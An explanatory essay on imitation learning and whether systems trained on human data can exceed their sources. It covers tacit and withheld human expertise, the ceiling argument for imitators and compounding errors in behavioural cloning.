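# Learning from human data when people show only part of what they can do: the limits of imitation and the bootstrapping problem

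## Learning from what people do, write and judge

Much of machine learning consists of training a system on records of human activity, such as games people played, pages they wrote and ratings they gave. These records hold only part of what those people can do, which raises the question of whether a system trained to copy them can do more. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models on human games from Lichess, a free online chess server, using only games by players rated below 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. (A rating is a number computed from a player's results; 1000 is weak.) Each model received its games as plain text, the moves followed by the result, and learned to predict what came next. It did not receive the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

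Two of the three chess models played above the rating cap on the games they were trained on, though only at a low sampling temperature. One would expect a model trained on games by 1000-rated players to play at about their level or a bit worse, since copies tend to lose something. Whether a model beat the people it learned from depends on how their ability is measured. A 1000-rated player may be much stronger with an hour to think than in a rushed game. The games also came from many players, who don't all make the same mistakes, so the model could be compared with one player or with the group's combined judgment.

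### What a system does with human data

The source is the person, group or model whose behaviour, text or labels a system learns from. Human sources supply demonstrations, text and judgements, and training uses each differently.

A demonstration is a record of someone performing a task. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of the field, treat it as a list of pairs, each holding a situation and the action the expert took there. From such pairs a system learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A chess policy might give, for some position, 50% to castling, 30% to a pawn push and the rest to other moves. Imitation learning means training a system to act as its source acted in the same situation. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction: here is the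 situation, guess the action. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{(o,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log \pi(a\mid o)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o$ is what the source observed, $a$ is what the source then did, and $\pi(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the learner's policy gives to that action. The sum shrinks as the learner puts more probability on the recorded actions. No term measures whether an action was good, so bad actions count as much as good ones.

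Imitation extends beyond board games and robots. In *How common is imitation?* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that image recognisers copy the people who labelled the images, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. He thought imitation was a dominant way of training, though researchers didn't usually call it that.

Text works the same way, with the next word as the action. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Suppose that a hundred people have each finished the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and that 60 wrote Canberra, 30 wrote Sydney and 10 wrote Melbourne. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum above divided by the number of examples. This is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A model that gives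 the three cities 60%, 30% and 10% has a loss of about 0.90 (with natural logarithms), and no other set of probabilities has a lower one. A model that gives Canberra 98% and the other two 1% each has a higher loss, about 1.85, even though it is more likely to give the correct answer.

Temperature is applied only after training, when the model produces text. At temperature 1, the model draws each word with the probability it learned, so it writes Sydney 30% of the time. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between probabilities. The usual method raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of Canberra rises from 60% to 78%, and at 0.1 it reaches 99.9%, though the model has learned nothing new. If most of the hundred people had written Sydney, a low temperature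 would have made the model write Sydney nearly every time.

Human judgements enter at a later stage. Developers commonly begin by training a base model further on instructions with human-written answers. This is still imitation and uses the same cross-entropy loss, but *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) specifies that only the words of the answer count towards the loss. People then compare several of the model's own outputs and pick the better ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives as an advantage of this method that people don't have to write a perfect answer themselves. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome or action is, and reinforcement learning is training by trial, in which actions that earn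 more reward become more likely. For a language model, this means raising the probability of the answers people prefer and lowering that of the ones they don't, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

People supply the actions in demonstrations and text, but a system that learns from their judgements produces its own actions, and people only have to recognise a good one. Rewards also don't have to depend on anyone's opinion. A chess program, for example, can use the result of the game as its reward. Christiano listed reinforcement learning and game-playing programs as the main exceptions to his claim about imitation.

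### What people can do and what the data show

Expressed competence is the part of a source's ability that shows in the training data, and unexpressed competence is the rest. A chess player may understand why a plan works but leave only the moves in the record. Even the record of a choice between two options can leave out information. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a vehicle at a crossroads. An imitation learner receives only the label "turn right", while a network that learns from another network can receive the probabilities of both turns.

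Linguistics has an older, related pair of terms. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, separated competence, a speaker-hearer's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Speech cannot directly reflect this knowledge, because it is full of false starts and changes of plan and is restricted by the limits of memory. One of his example sentences begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", which English grammar allows but people avoid saying. Recorded speech alone would therefore contain almost no evidence of the knowledge that makes such sentences possible. A child learning to talk faces much the same problem, having to work out the system of rules from performance. Asking speakers isn't a reliable solution, because they follow rules they cannot state, and Chomsky warned that their reports about their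 own competence may be wrong.

The distinction between expressed and unexpressed competence only partly resembles Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Chomsky's competence belongs to an ideal speaker in a uniform community, who knows the language perfectly and has no lapses of memory or attention. Expressed and unexpressed competence belong to actual people, who differ from one another, and apply to any task. Performance is behaviour, including its mistakes, whereas expressed competence is only the ability that the behaviour reveals. A file of chess games, for example, contains both that ability and the players' blunders. The boundary between expressed and unexpressed competence also depends on what is recorded, while Chomsky's does not. If the same players annotate their games, some of their reasoning moves from unexpressed to expressed, although none of them has become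 any better at chess.

Linguists have never agreed on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Supporters of usage-based theories hold that what he called competence grows out of use. The disagreement also affects how language models are interpreted. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) accepts that models trained on human text can serve as models of performance, but treats whether any of them models competence as a much harder question, because the answer depends on controversial theory, including how closely performance reflects competence.

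Trained systems can also have abilities that their own behaviour does not show. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes this without assuming that a machine knows things as a person does. It defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can succeed without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. The paper discusses an experiment in which Hu and Frank tested language models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Asking a model directly which sentence was better often gave poorer results than comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two. Base models are especially likely to do worse when asked directly. *Agentic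 Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may fail a test about other people's false beliefs only because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns a higher probability to the right completion.

So the data may not show everything people can do, and a trained model's answers may not show everything the model can do. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that scores higher after further training has gained a new ability or whether the training brought out one it already had.

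### Five ways to exceed the source

The claim that a system is better than its source has at least five readings, and they differ enormously in how much they ask.

| Standard of comparison | What the system has to beat | In the chess case |
|---|---|---|
| The average contributor | The mean score of the people in the data | A typical player below the cap |
| The best contributor as shown in the data | The highest score earned by any one person's recorded behaviour | The strongest player below the cap, playing as in the recorded games |
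| That contributor at their best | The same person rested, attentive and with enough time | That player with an hour for every move |
| All contributors working together | What the group could do by pooling its knowledge | Thousands of such players arguing over each move |
| Anything no person has done | The whole of human achievement, inside and outside the data | A strategy that no human player has ever found |

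Zhang and colleagues use the best contributor as shown in the data. They write $f_1,\dots,f_k$ for the policies of the $k$ contributors, $\hat f$ for the trained model, and $R$ for the average reward that a policy earns over a set of test situations. The model "transcends" its sources if

$$R(\hat f) > \max_{i} R(f_i)$$

Replacing the right-hand side with the mean of the $R(f_i)$ would set an easier standard, that of the average contributor. Each $f_i$ describes how a contributor acted when producing the data, so the inequality does not cover how that person might have played on a better day. The authors write that the effect they found removes errors and is no evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not devise.

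Whether a model outperforms people also depends on the test, because $R$ is an average. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model copies a group of people rather than any one person. Their example of exceeding individuals is a chatbot that can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well. Suppose a cryptographer and a lawyer each score 90 in their own field and 10 in the other's. On a test with equal parts of both, each averages 50. A model that scores 70 in both fields beats them both by the inequality above, but it loses to each expert in that expert's field. If the two work together and each answers the questions in their own field, they score 90. Abreu and colleagues also study questions that no single expert in the data could answer, because the answer combines facts that different experts hold. A model that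 gets these right has done something none of its sources could do alone, but the experts could have done it by talking to each other.

Many disputes about whether machines have overtaken people come from confusing these standards. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, complains that claims of AI victory often rest on mediocre human performance. His example is a study in which Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum with the answers physicians had posted there. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. That is a large gap between ChatGPT's answers and what those physicians posted, but it is much weaker evidence about what they would have written for a patient in their own practice. A headline that says "AI beats doctors" confuses the two. *A framework for rigorous evaluation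 of human performance* also notes that people tire and algorithms do not, so a person's recorded score on a long test can be well below that person's best.

Critics of AI make the opposite mistake. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Someone who objects that the chess model invented no new strategy is right, but has changed the standard from the best contributor's performance in the data to something no person has done. Unequal preparation can also bias a comparison. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences after receiving instructions and training that the models did not. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

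### The bootstrapping problem

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis state that imitation learning does not generally aim to outdo the expert, though they list some methods that add a further mechanism to improve on poor demonstrations. The ceiling argument is the stronger claim that a system trained only to imitate *cannot* do better than its source. Bootstrapping is the attempt to get past that limit by starting a system on human data, then improving it with data produced by the system or by people using it. The bootstrapping problem is to explain where further improvement comes from if human data set the limit, and how that improvement starts.

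*Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, an essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, suggests that a system could keep improving through imitation if it copied a person helped by AI assistants that were trained in the same way. In chess, these assistants might evaluate moves or pick out the key considerations in a position. The person would play better with the assistants than alone, and the next system would copy that better play, giving the person better assistants for the next round. The essay presents this as a research direction and reports no experiment.

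Getting started is hard, especially in reinforcement learning. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes a "cold start" problem in one such method. When a model's chance of success is close to zero, the gradient (the signal for how to adjust the model) vanishes, and the model fails to learn. For example, a program that moves at random against a strong chess opponent will practically never win, so it can't learn from a reward for winning. Copying behaviour first, even poor behaviour, can raise the chance of success from near zero. The learner in *The Blindfolded Controller* first imitates a decision model that chooses actions without seeing the environment or the reward, then improves on what it copied through reinforcement learning.

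## What people can do that never reaches the data

How much a system could gain by improving on its human data depends partly on how much ability the data leave out. A skill can be missing because people cannot describe it, weren't trying very hard, preferred to keep it to themselves, or did the work when nobody was recording it. What helps with one of these causes may be useless for another. A patient interviewer can draw more out of a surgeon who forgets to mention a step, but probably not out of a machinist who doesn't want the foreman to know how fast he can work.

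### Skill that people cannot describe

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot put it into words. His example was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a large crowd, but hardly anyone can explain how. O'Connor quotes his summary, "We can know more than we can tell," in the newspaper column *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* If Polanyi was right, a system that learns only from what people write and say will miss much of what they can do.

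Surgeons often teach by talking while they operate, so researchers can measure how much they leave out. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three expert surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, to a trainee who only watched. They told the surgeons to think aloud and describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory. The lead researcher then reviewed the tapes and asked each surgeon probing questions, a method called cognitive task analysis. The team used these interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 essential steps and another of decisions, and counted how many items each surgeon had covered on film.

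| Surgeon | Steps: said what to do | Steps: explained how to do it | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

(The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The percentages come closer to fitting 16, though 7 out of 16 would round to 44% rather than 43%.)

Even the most thorough of the three teachers explained only half the steps and fewer than half of the decisions. All three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers, and they knew researchers were studying how completely they taught. The decisions on the list included important ones, such as how hard the surgeon can push the instrument without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure.

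Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. With years of practice, experts come to perform a skill without conscious attention and lose access to its parts. But a surgeon might also leave things out deliberately, to avoid swamping a beginner. The researchers tried to guard against this by having the surgeons recall the procedure from memory, again with instructions to leave nothing out, but the percentages come only from the teaching tapes. The study also had only three surgeons, one recording of each, and a single analyst, so nobody checked the scoring. The researchers found no agreed standard for the procedure, and built their checklists from interviews with the same three surgeons. If all three failed to mention a step in the interviews, the checklists would lack it too, and the study would undercount the omissions. If one surgeon's personal habit got onto a checklist,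 the other two would be marked as omitting something they never do.

A later study of a different operation used a somewhat better standard. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) covers the cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the front of the neck that lets a patient breathe. The researchers filmed three experts teaching the operation, and brought in three more surgeons before settling on a list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 71% of the steps that concerned clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time.

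The 2014 study also distinguished steps that experts leave out from steps they can't describe. Experts described an average of 44% of the steps when interviewers simply let them talk, and 66% with cognitive task analysis. So a large part of the missing knowledge wasn't tacit in Polanyi's sense, because experts could describe it when asked the right questions. The remaining third may be closer to what he meant, although some of it could reflect experts who do the operation differently from the list.

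Asking the right questions takes a lot of time. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their analysis of a single procedure took about 30 hours, and they cite 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise. At that rate, it seems unlikely that anyone could cover a whole profession through interviews.

It may be easier to collect experts' decisions than their explanations. O'Connor describes an experiment at Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, which wanted language models to pick out the news stories and financial documents that mattered to its investment decisions. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right only about 50% of the time, and better-written instructions didn't help. Bridgewater's team thought that instructions could convey only the part of an expert's intuition that the expert could put into words. They then used their experts and data to train a smaller model further,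 and it was right about 85% of the time. We would expect this improvement if the experts' judgements expressed knowledge that their instructions did not. However, the firm was reporting on its own system, and some of the gain may have come from house conventions that the experts could have written down.

### Ordinary effort and best effort

People also leave ability out of the data because they rarely do their best. Industrial psychologists distinguish typical performance, what people do from day to day, from maximum performance, what they do in a short test when they know someone is evaluating them. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli drew this distinction in a 1988 study that compared supermarket cashiers' speed on ordinary shifts with their speed in a brief test.

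*Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) explains the distinction between typical and maximum performance. Performance depends on both ability and motivation. On an ordinary day, people are barely aware that anyone might be watching, nobody has told them to do their best, and the day is long, so they choose how hard to work and for how long. In a short test with an examiner present, nearly everyone tries hard, so differences in motivation matter less and the results mostly reflect ability. DuBois and colleagues found modest support for this among cashiers, whose general mental ability predicted their maximum speed slightly better than their typical speed.

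Klehe and Anderson checked whether motivation rises under test conditions, which earlier researchers had assumed without measuring. They had 138 students spend an hour and a half looking up the prices of 103 computer products on two retailers' websites. The students couldn't use the sites' quick search, so they had to click through the catalogues and tell apart monitors with almost identical names. Eight other people gave up, complaining that the work was too tiring or boring. Under maximum-performance conditions the students worked harder, and how well they did became more closely related to their knowledge and skill and less closely related to their effort. This was a laboratory task with student volunteers, so the size of the effect may well differ in a real job, but the direction is what the theory predicts.

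Typical and maximum performance are only moderately related. Across the studies that have compared them, the correlation is about 0.42, where 1 would mean that either could be predicted perfectly from the other. Typical performance therefore accounts for only about 18% (0.42 squared) of the variation in maximum performance. Someone who ranks high on ordinary days may rank a good deal lower when everyone is trying their hardest.

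Much of the data people generate comes from conditions closer to typical than to maximum performance. A forum reply, an internal email or a quick game of online chess is seldom anyone's best work, whereas an exam script or a tournament game comes closer. The difference between everyday and best work also affects whom developers choose to copy. In *Labor as Capital*, a draft economics paper, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) report that AI firms building customer-service assistants often ask a company for recordings of its top performers. If "top" means the best everyday results, the AI firm will get people who are both motivated and able, and may miss a more able colleague who is bored.

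Effort varies, however, so a long record of someone's work will usually include some good days. The ability is then in the data, but behavioural cloning copies the good days and the many mediocre ones in proportion to how often each occurs. This is a milder problem than when people take care never to show what they can do.

### Holding back on purpose

Factory workers were holding back output long before anyone thought of training a machine on their work. Stanley Mathewson's book *Restriction of output among unorganized workers* (1931) describes the practice among workers who had no union to organise a slowdown. In 1952, the sociologist Donald Roy published a close study of one machine shop, based on participant observation, in which the researcher takes part in the life of the group. Roy found that the machinists, who were paid by the piece, held production down "day in and day out", and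 that sticking to a quota was only one of several ways they did it.

Workers can have a good reason to hold back. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) describes the ratchet effect as workers producing less than they could because they expect high output to raise what their employer demands of them later. Suppose a machinist can make 120 parts a day and earns $1 for each. If he makes all 120, he earns $120 a day until management notices and cuts the rate to 80 cents, after which the same work earns him $96. If he had kept to 100 parts, he would still be earning $100 for less work. The paper notes that evidence from real workplaces is largely anecdotal, because restricted output is hard to identify. Someone watching this machinist make 100 parts a day can't tell that he could make 120.

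Recording work in order to train AI gives people a new version of the same reason. In the ratchet effect a good record raises the target, whereas here it helps to build a substitute for the worker. Cullen and colleagues model this with one firm, several workers and two periods. Worker $j$ has skill $\theta_j$, which is the most that this worker could contribute, and chooses an actual contribution $k_j$ that can be lower. The firm trains an AI system on everyone's contributions in the first period, and $\alpha(k)$ is the quality of that system. In the second period the worker's wage is

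$$w_j=\gamma\,\max\bigl(0,\ \theta_j-\alpha(k)\bigr)$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the worker's bargaining strength. The firm pays only for what the worker adds beyond the AI. Take a worker with a skill of 100 and a bargaining strength of one half. Without any AI the wage is 50. If the AI reaches a quality of 60, the wage falls to 20. If the workers hide enough to keep the AI at 30, it falls only to 35.

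Hiding can take effort, because workers must avoid monitored channels or work in a way that leaves no useful record. It also benefits them less when colleagues have already taught the system most of what it needs, so in the model openness by some workers encourages openness by others. When hiding takes no effort, everyone can end up contributing nothing in the first period, leaving both the firm and its workers worse off than if the AI had never existed. Giving each worker ownership of their own data removes the motive to hide, but any worker who sells their data weakens the bargaining position of the others. Cullen and colleagues argue that collective ownership would avoid this.

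So people have an incentive to hold back, but they may not act on it. Many of the recent reports describe worry or protest instead. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) covers thousands of factory workers who wear cameras to produce training data for robots, though many of them fear for their jobs. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that Meta told its American staff in April 2026 that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens, with no way to opt out on a work laptop. More than 1,800 people signed a petition in protest, but signing it doesn't change what the software records.

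Surveys come a little closer to behaviour. In early 2025 Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 American workers one of two short videos about AI in the workplace. Only one video explained that employers can train AI on records of people's work. Workers who saw it scored 35% higher on an index of unwillingness to share their knowledge, for instance by documenting what they do or giving a recorded demonstration. They were also more likely to say that they would work more slowly or evade monitoring, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results concern only what people say they would do. Michelle (2026) reports in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* that workers are already withholding their expertise from colleagues, as fears grow that companies could use it to train AI. That is a claim about actual behaviour, but a short news article is weak evidence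 for it.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the economists' experiment, from a March 2026 draft, in which 971 people could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past survey answers. Among those who had watched a video about AI training on such records, 41% refused, compared with 25% of those whose video left this out. The people who refused gave up money rather than just stating an opinion, but they were withholding answers they had already given, which isn't the same as doing a job worse on purpose.

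The best-documented case comes from two garment factories near Delhi. The Wire's *Told to train AI models Indian workers fought back*, first published by openDemocracy, draws on interviews with 20 workers whose employers had them wear head-mounted cameras for two weeks in the spring of 2026. Nobody told them why. At one factory, some tailors opened the cameras, put the memory cards into their phones and found recordings of their hands and voices. Workers at both factories stopped wearing the cameras, or kept taking them off and putting them back on to make the footage useless. One manager said that no worker had kept the camera on for all eight hours. One tailor said he would have preferred not to wear a camera if he had known it was for training a robot. Workers also had other reasons to object, because the cameras gave people headaches and their employers also wanted to use the footage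 to measure idle time.

*Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Newslaundry, 2026) describes a different outcome. A grocer who was paid to wear a similar camera knew the footage was for teaching robots, and he did his regular work. Pay and an honest explanation may have made the difference, but two news reports are not enough to establish that.

In the garment factories, people withheld footage. There is much less evidence of skilled workers deliberately working below their ability on camera so that a machine learns less. That would be a worse problem for anyone training a system, because a developer can see that four hours of video are missing but can't tell from the video whether slow sewing is deliberate.

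### Which work leaves a record

Even people who try hard and hide nothing contribute only what someone records and keeps. O'Connor notes that programmers had left vast amounts of public material on forums such as Stack Overflow, while the web has no such material for many other jobs. Chess is an extreme case, since online servers routinely save every move of every game, but nobody keeps a comparable record of how a good nurse calms a frightened patient.

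Inside companies, the record of how people work depends on what the employer chose to monitor. In a survey by Cullen and colleagues, 82% of workers believed their employer tracked their productivity, but only 35% reported audio recording and 26% screen recording. A company may therefore know how many claims an employee settled in a week but have no record of how. About 60% of the workers also had work-related information in personal messages or in their history with a personal AI account. In areas such as project management and dealing with clients, more than 80% said they had at least some expertise that their employer's documents didn't contain.

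Selection can also make people look better than they are. Suppose a surgeon performs a hundred operations and releases videos of the ten that went most smoothly. The videos show operations that are better than the surgeon's average, but they don't show what the surgeon does when a patient starts to bleed, which may be the most valuable skill. More videos of smooth operations would not show it either. Finished writing has a similar gap because it seldom includes the reasoning and failed attempts behind it.

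Human data can exceed people's typical performance in some ways and fall short of their ability in others. For example, a collection of top performers' best calls is above the workforce's typical level but leaves out most of what the workforce knows.

### A step on video and a player at half strength

A camera can capture steps that a surgeon's words leave out. One item on the colonoscopy checklist is to suck out air while withdrawing the instrument. If a surgeon always does this without mentioning it, a system trained on transcripts will have no record of the step, but suitable video would show it. Cullen and colleagues cite a surgical robot that learned suturing and other procedures from videos of keyhole operations, so at least some manual skill can be learned from footage.

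Video does less well with decisions. The colonoscopy list includes considering whether to give glucagon, a drug that can relax the bowel. A surgeon who thinks about it and decides against it does nothing that a camera could pick up. One video contains only the option that the surgeon took, but hundreds of them, together with the patients' records, might allow a system to work out when the surgeon gives the drug. How hard to push the instrument is difficult in another way, because force barely shows in a picture, and recording it would take a sensor. (Demonstrations by remote control add a further loss, as the controls may not let people use all of their skill.)

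In all of these examples the surgeon is really exercising the skill, so a better instrument can capture it. A chess expert who decides to play at half strength is a harder case. Suppose that the expert imitates a mediocre player so well that the two would produce any given set of games with the same probability. Write $E$ for the possibility that the games come from the expert in disguise, $M$ for the possibility that they come from the honest mediocre player, and $D$ for the games themselves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

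$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(M\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid M)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(M)}$$

The first fraction on the right equals 1 because both players were equally likely to produce these games, so seeing the games does not change the odds. If one such player in ten is a disguised expert, a learner that has studied a million of the player's games should still put the chance at one in ten. A larger model or a better training method would not help, because the games contain no evidence about whether the player is a disguised expert. Behavioural cloning would learn the same policy from either player. In the notation of Cullen and colleagues, a worker with a skill of 100 who contributes 50 looks the same as a worker with a skill of 50 who contributes all of it.

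Real experts probably could not disguise themselves so perfectly. Suppose that in certain difficult positions a mediocre player finds the best move 1% of the time, while an expert posing as one plays it 2% of the time out of habit. The games then contain some evidence of the disguise, but it accumulates slowly. If the player really is an expert, a learner needs about 1,200 of these positions on average before the odds that the player is a disguised expert rise a hundredfold. Even then, the learner would know that the player is hiding something, but very little about how the player would handle the positions at full strength.

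The problem can also arise without deceit. An expert who is tired or bored can produce the same games as a mediocre player who is concentrating. A model that plays slightly better than these games has surpassed the mediocre player's full ability, but only the expert's performance in the data. To find out which has happened, someone has to look at other evidence, such as the player's tournament results, or offer a prize large enough to make an expert play at full strength.

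| Cause | What is missing | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot describe the skill | How to carry out a step, and many of the decisions behind it | Structured interviews, which recover part of it at great cost; video and sensors; experts' judgements on many examples |
| People make an ordinary effort | Their best work, which is rare in the record or absent from it | Short tests that people take seriously; selecting each person's best recorded work |
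| People hold back on purpose | Speed, methods or footage that they would rather keep to themselves | Pay, an honest explanation and control over the data; stakes high enough to make hiding costly |
| Nobody records or releases the work | Whole occupations, private exchanges, and failures and how people recovered from them | Recording ordinary and unsuccessful work as well as the best |
| An expert and a weaker person leave identical data | Any sign of which of them produced it | Nothing in the data; only outside evidence, such as other records of the same person or a test with more at stake |

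## Why an imitator should do no better than the people it copies

Suppose that the gaps in the record didn't matter, and that everyone in the data had worked at full strength with a camera running. There would still be a reason to doubt that a system trained to copy these people could do better than they did. The ceiling argument goes as follows:

1. The best possible imitator reproduces the distribution of its data. In each situation, it gives every action the probability with which the sources took it.
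2. That distribution is a mixture of the sources' behaviour.
3. The expected reward of a mixture is an average of its members' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.
4. The behaviour in the data shows only the sources' expressed competence.

A system trained only to imitate can do no better than its best source did in the data, and it may fall well short of what that source could have done.

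### An average cannot beat its best member

The claim that the best imitator reproduces its data comes from the loss that training minimises. Write $p$ for the probabilities in the data and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The cross-entropy loss then splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the data are, and no model can change it. The other part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. In the example of Australia's capital, the entropy is about 0.90, which is the lowest loss any model could reach.

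Zhang and colleagues use this to prove a ceiling, which they call Proposition 1. For every situation $x$, one of $k$ sources supplies the answer $y$, and each source is equally likely to be the one who answers. The best imitator $\hat f$ is then the plain average of the sources' policies, and its average reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f_i(y\mid x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\hat f)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

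Take two chess players who each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes.

| Move | Player A | Player B | Model that samples from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best move | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A's usual mistake | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| B's usual mistake | 0% | 40% | 20% |

The model makes each player's mistakes half as often as that player does, but it makes both players' mistakes, so it still finds the best move only 60% of the time. (Always playing the most probable move would change this, but the model would no longer be sampling from the mixture.) If A found the best move 70% of the time and B 50%, the model would again score 60%, worse than A. An ideal imitator in this setting gets the mean score of its sources, so it ties with the best of them only if they are all equally good.

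The proof still works if some sources answer more often than others, as long as each source's share of the answers stays the same from one situation to the next. If A had supplied four fifths of the moves in every kind of position, the model would score a weighted average of the sources' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling may not hold if the shares vary, for instance if people mostly answer the questions they are good at.

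They also assume unlimited data, a learner that can fit any function, and a training set that contains every situation. The last assumption fails early in a chess game. After about move 15, most positions are too rare for every player to have faced them, so a model has to predict what the players would have done. The proof puts no limit on how good those predictions can be.

Proposition 1 concerns single answers, and applying it to a chain of actions takes more care. Suppose a lock has two dials. Ann always sets the first dial correctly and the second wrongly, Ben does the reverse, and neither ever opens the lock. A model that takes its own first setting into account will copy either Ann or Ben on both dials, so it will never open the lock either. A model that ignores its first setting gets each dial right half the time and opens the lock on one attempt in four. It does better than Ann and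 Ben only because it imitates them less accurately, producing combinations that neither of them tried. Language models do take their own earlier words into account, so one that imitated perfectly would behave like the first model.

The rewards in the inequality are for the recorded behaviour, so recording the players at full strength would raise the limit on the imitator but not remove it.

### Small errors that grow

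A real imitator learns from limited data and makes errors, which matter more in a long task than in a single prediction. Most learning theory assumes that a system meets the same kinds of situations in use as in training. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this assumption fails for imitation, because the learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. A careful driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain hardly any examples of steering back from the edge. A learner that drifts a little reaches positions it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

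Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's chance of choosing a wrong action in the situations that the source meets, and let $T$ be the number of steps in the task. Write $J$ for the total cost of a policy, with a cost of at most 1 per step, $\pi^*$ for the source's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the learner's. Ross and Bagnell's bound is

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that one mistake can spoil. In a 100-step task with a 1% error rate, the expected number of wrong steps depends heavily on what happens after a mistake.

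| After a mistake | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The learner carries on as if nothing had happened | 1 |
| Every step is wrong until a second mistake cancels the first | about 29 |
| Every remaining step is wrong | about 37 |
| Ross and Bagnell's upper bound | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula of Kääriäinen's that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reproduce:

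$$\frac T2-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

At this error rate the bound is useless, since no policy can get more than 100 steps out of 100 wrong. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bound falls to 10 wrong steps and the formula gives 4.7. Both are far above the 0.1 wrong steps expected if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

One remedy is to teach the learner what to do once it has gone wrong. Ross and colleagues do this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as behavioural cloning with an added interactive loop. The learner first trains on recordings of the source doing the task. It then attempts the task itself, and the source labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the source would have taken. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.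 In early rounds the source can take some of the actions, so that a poor learner doesn't spend all its time in situations that a better one would never reach.

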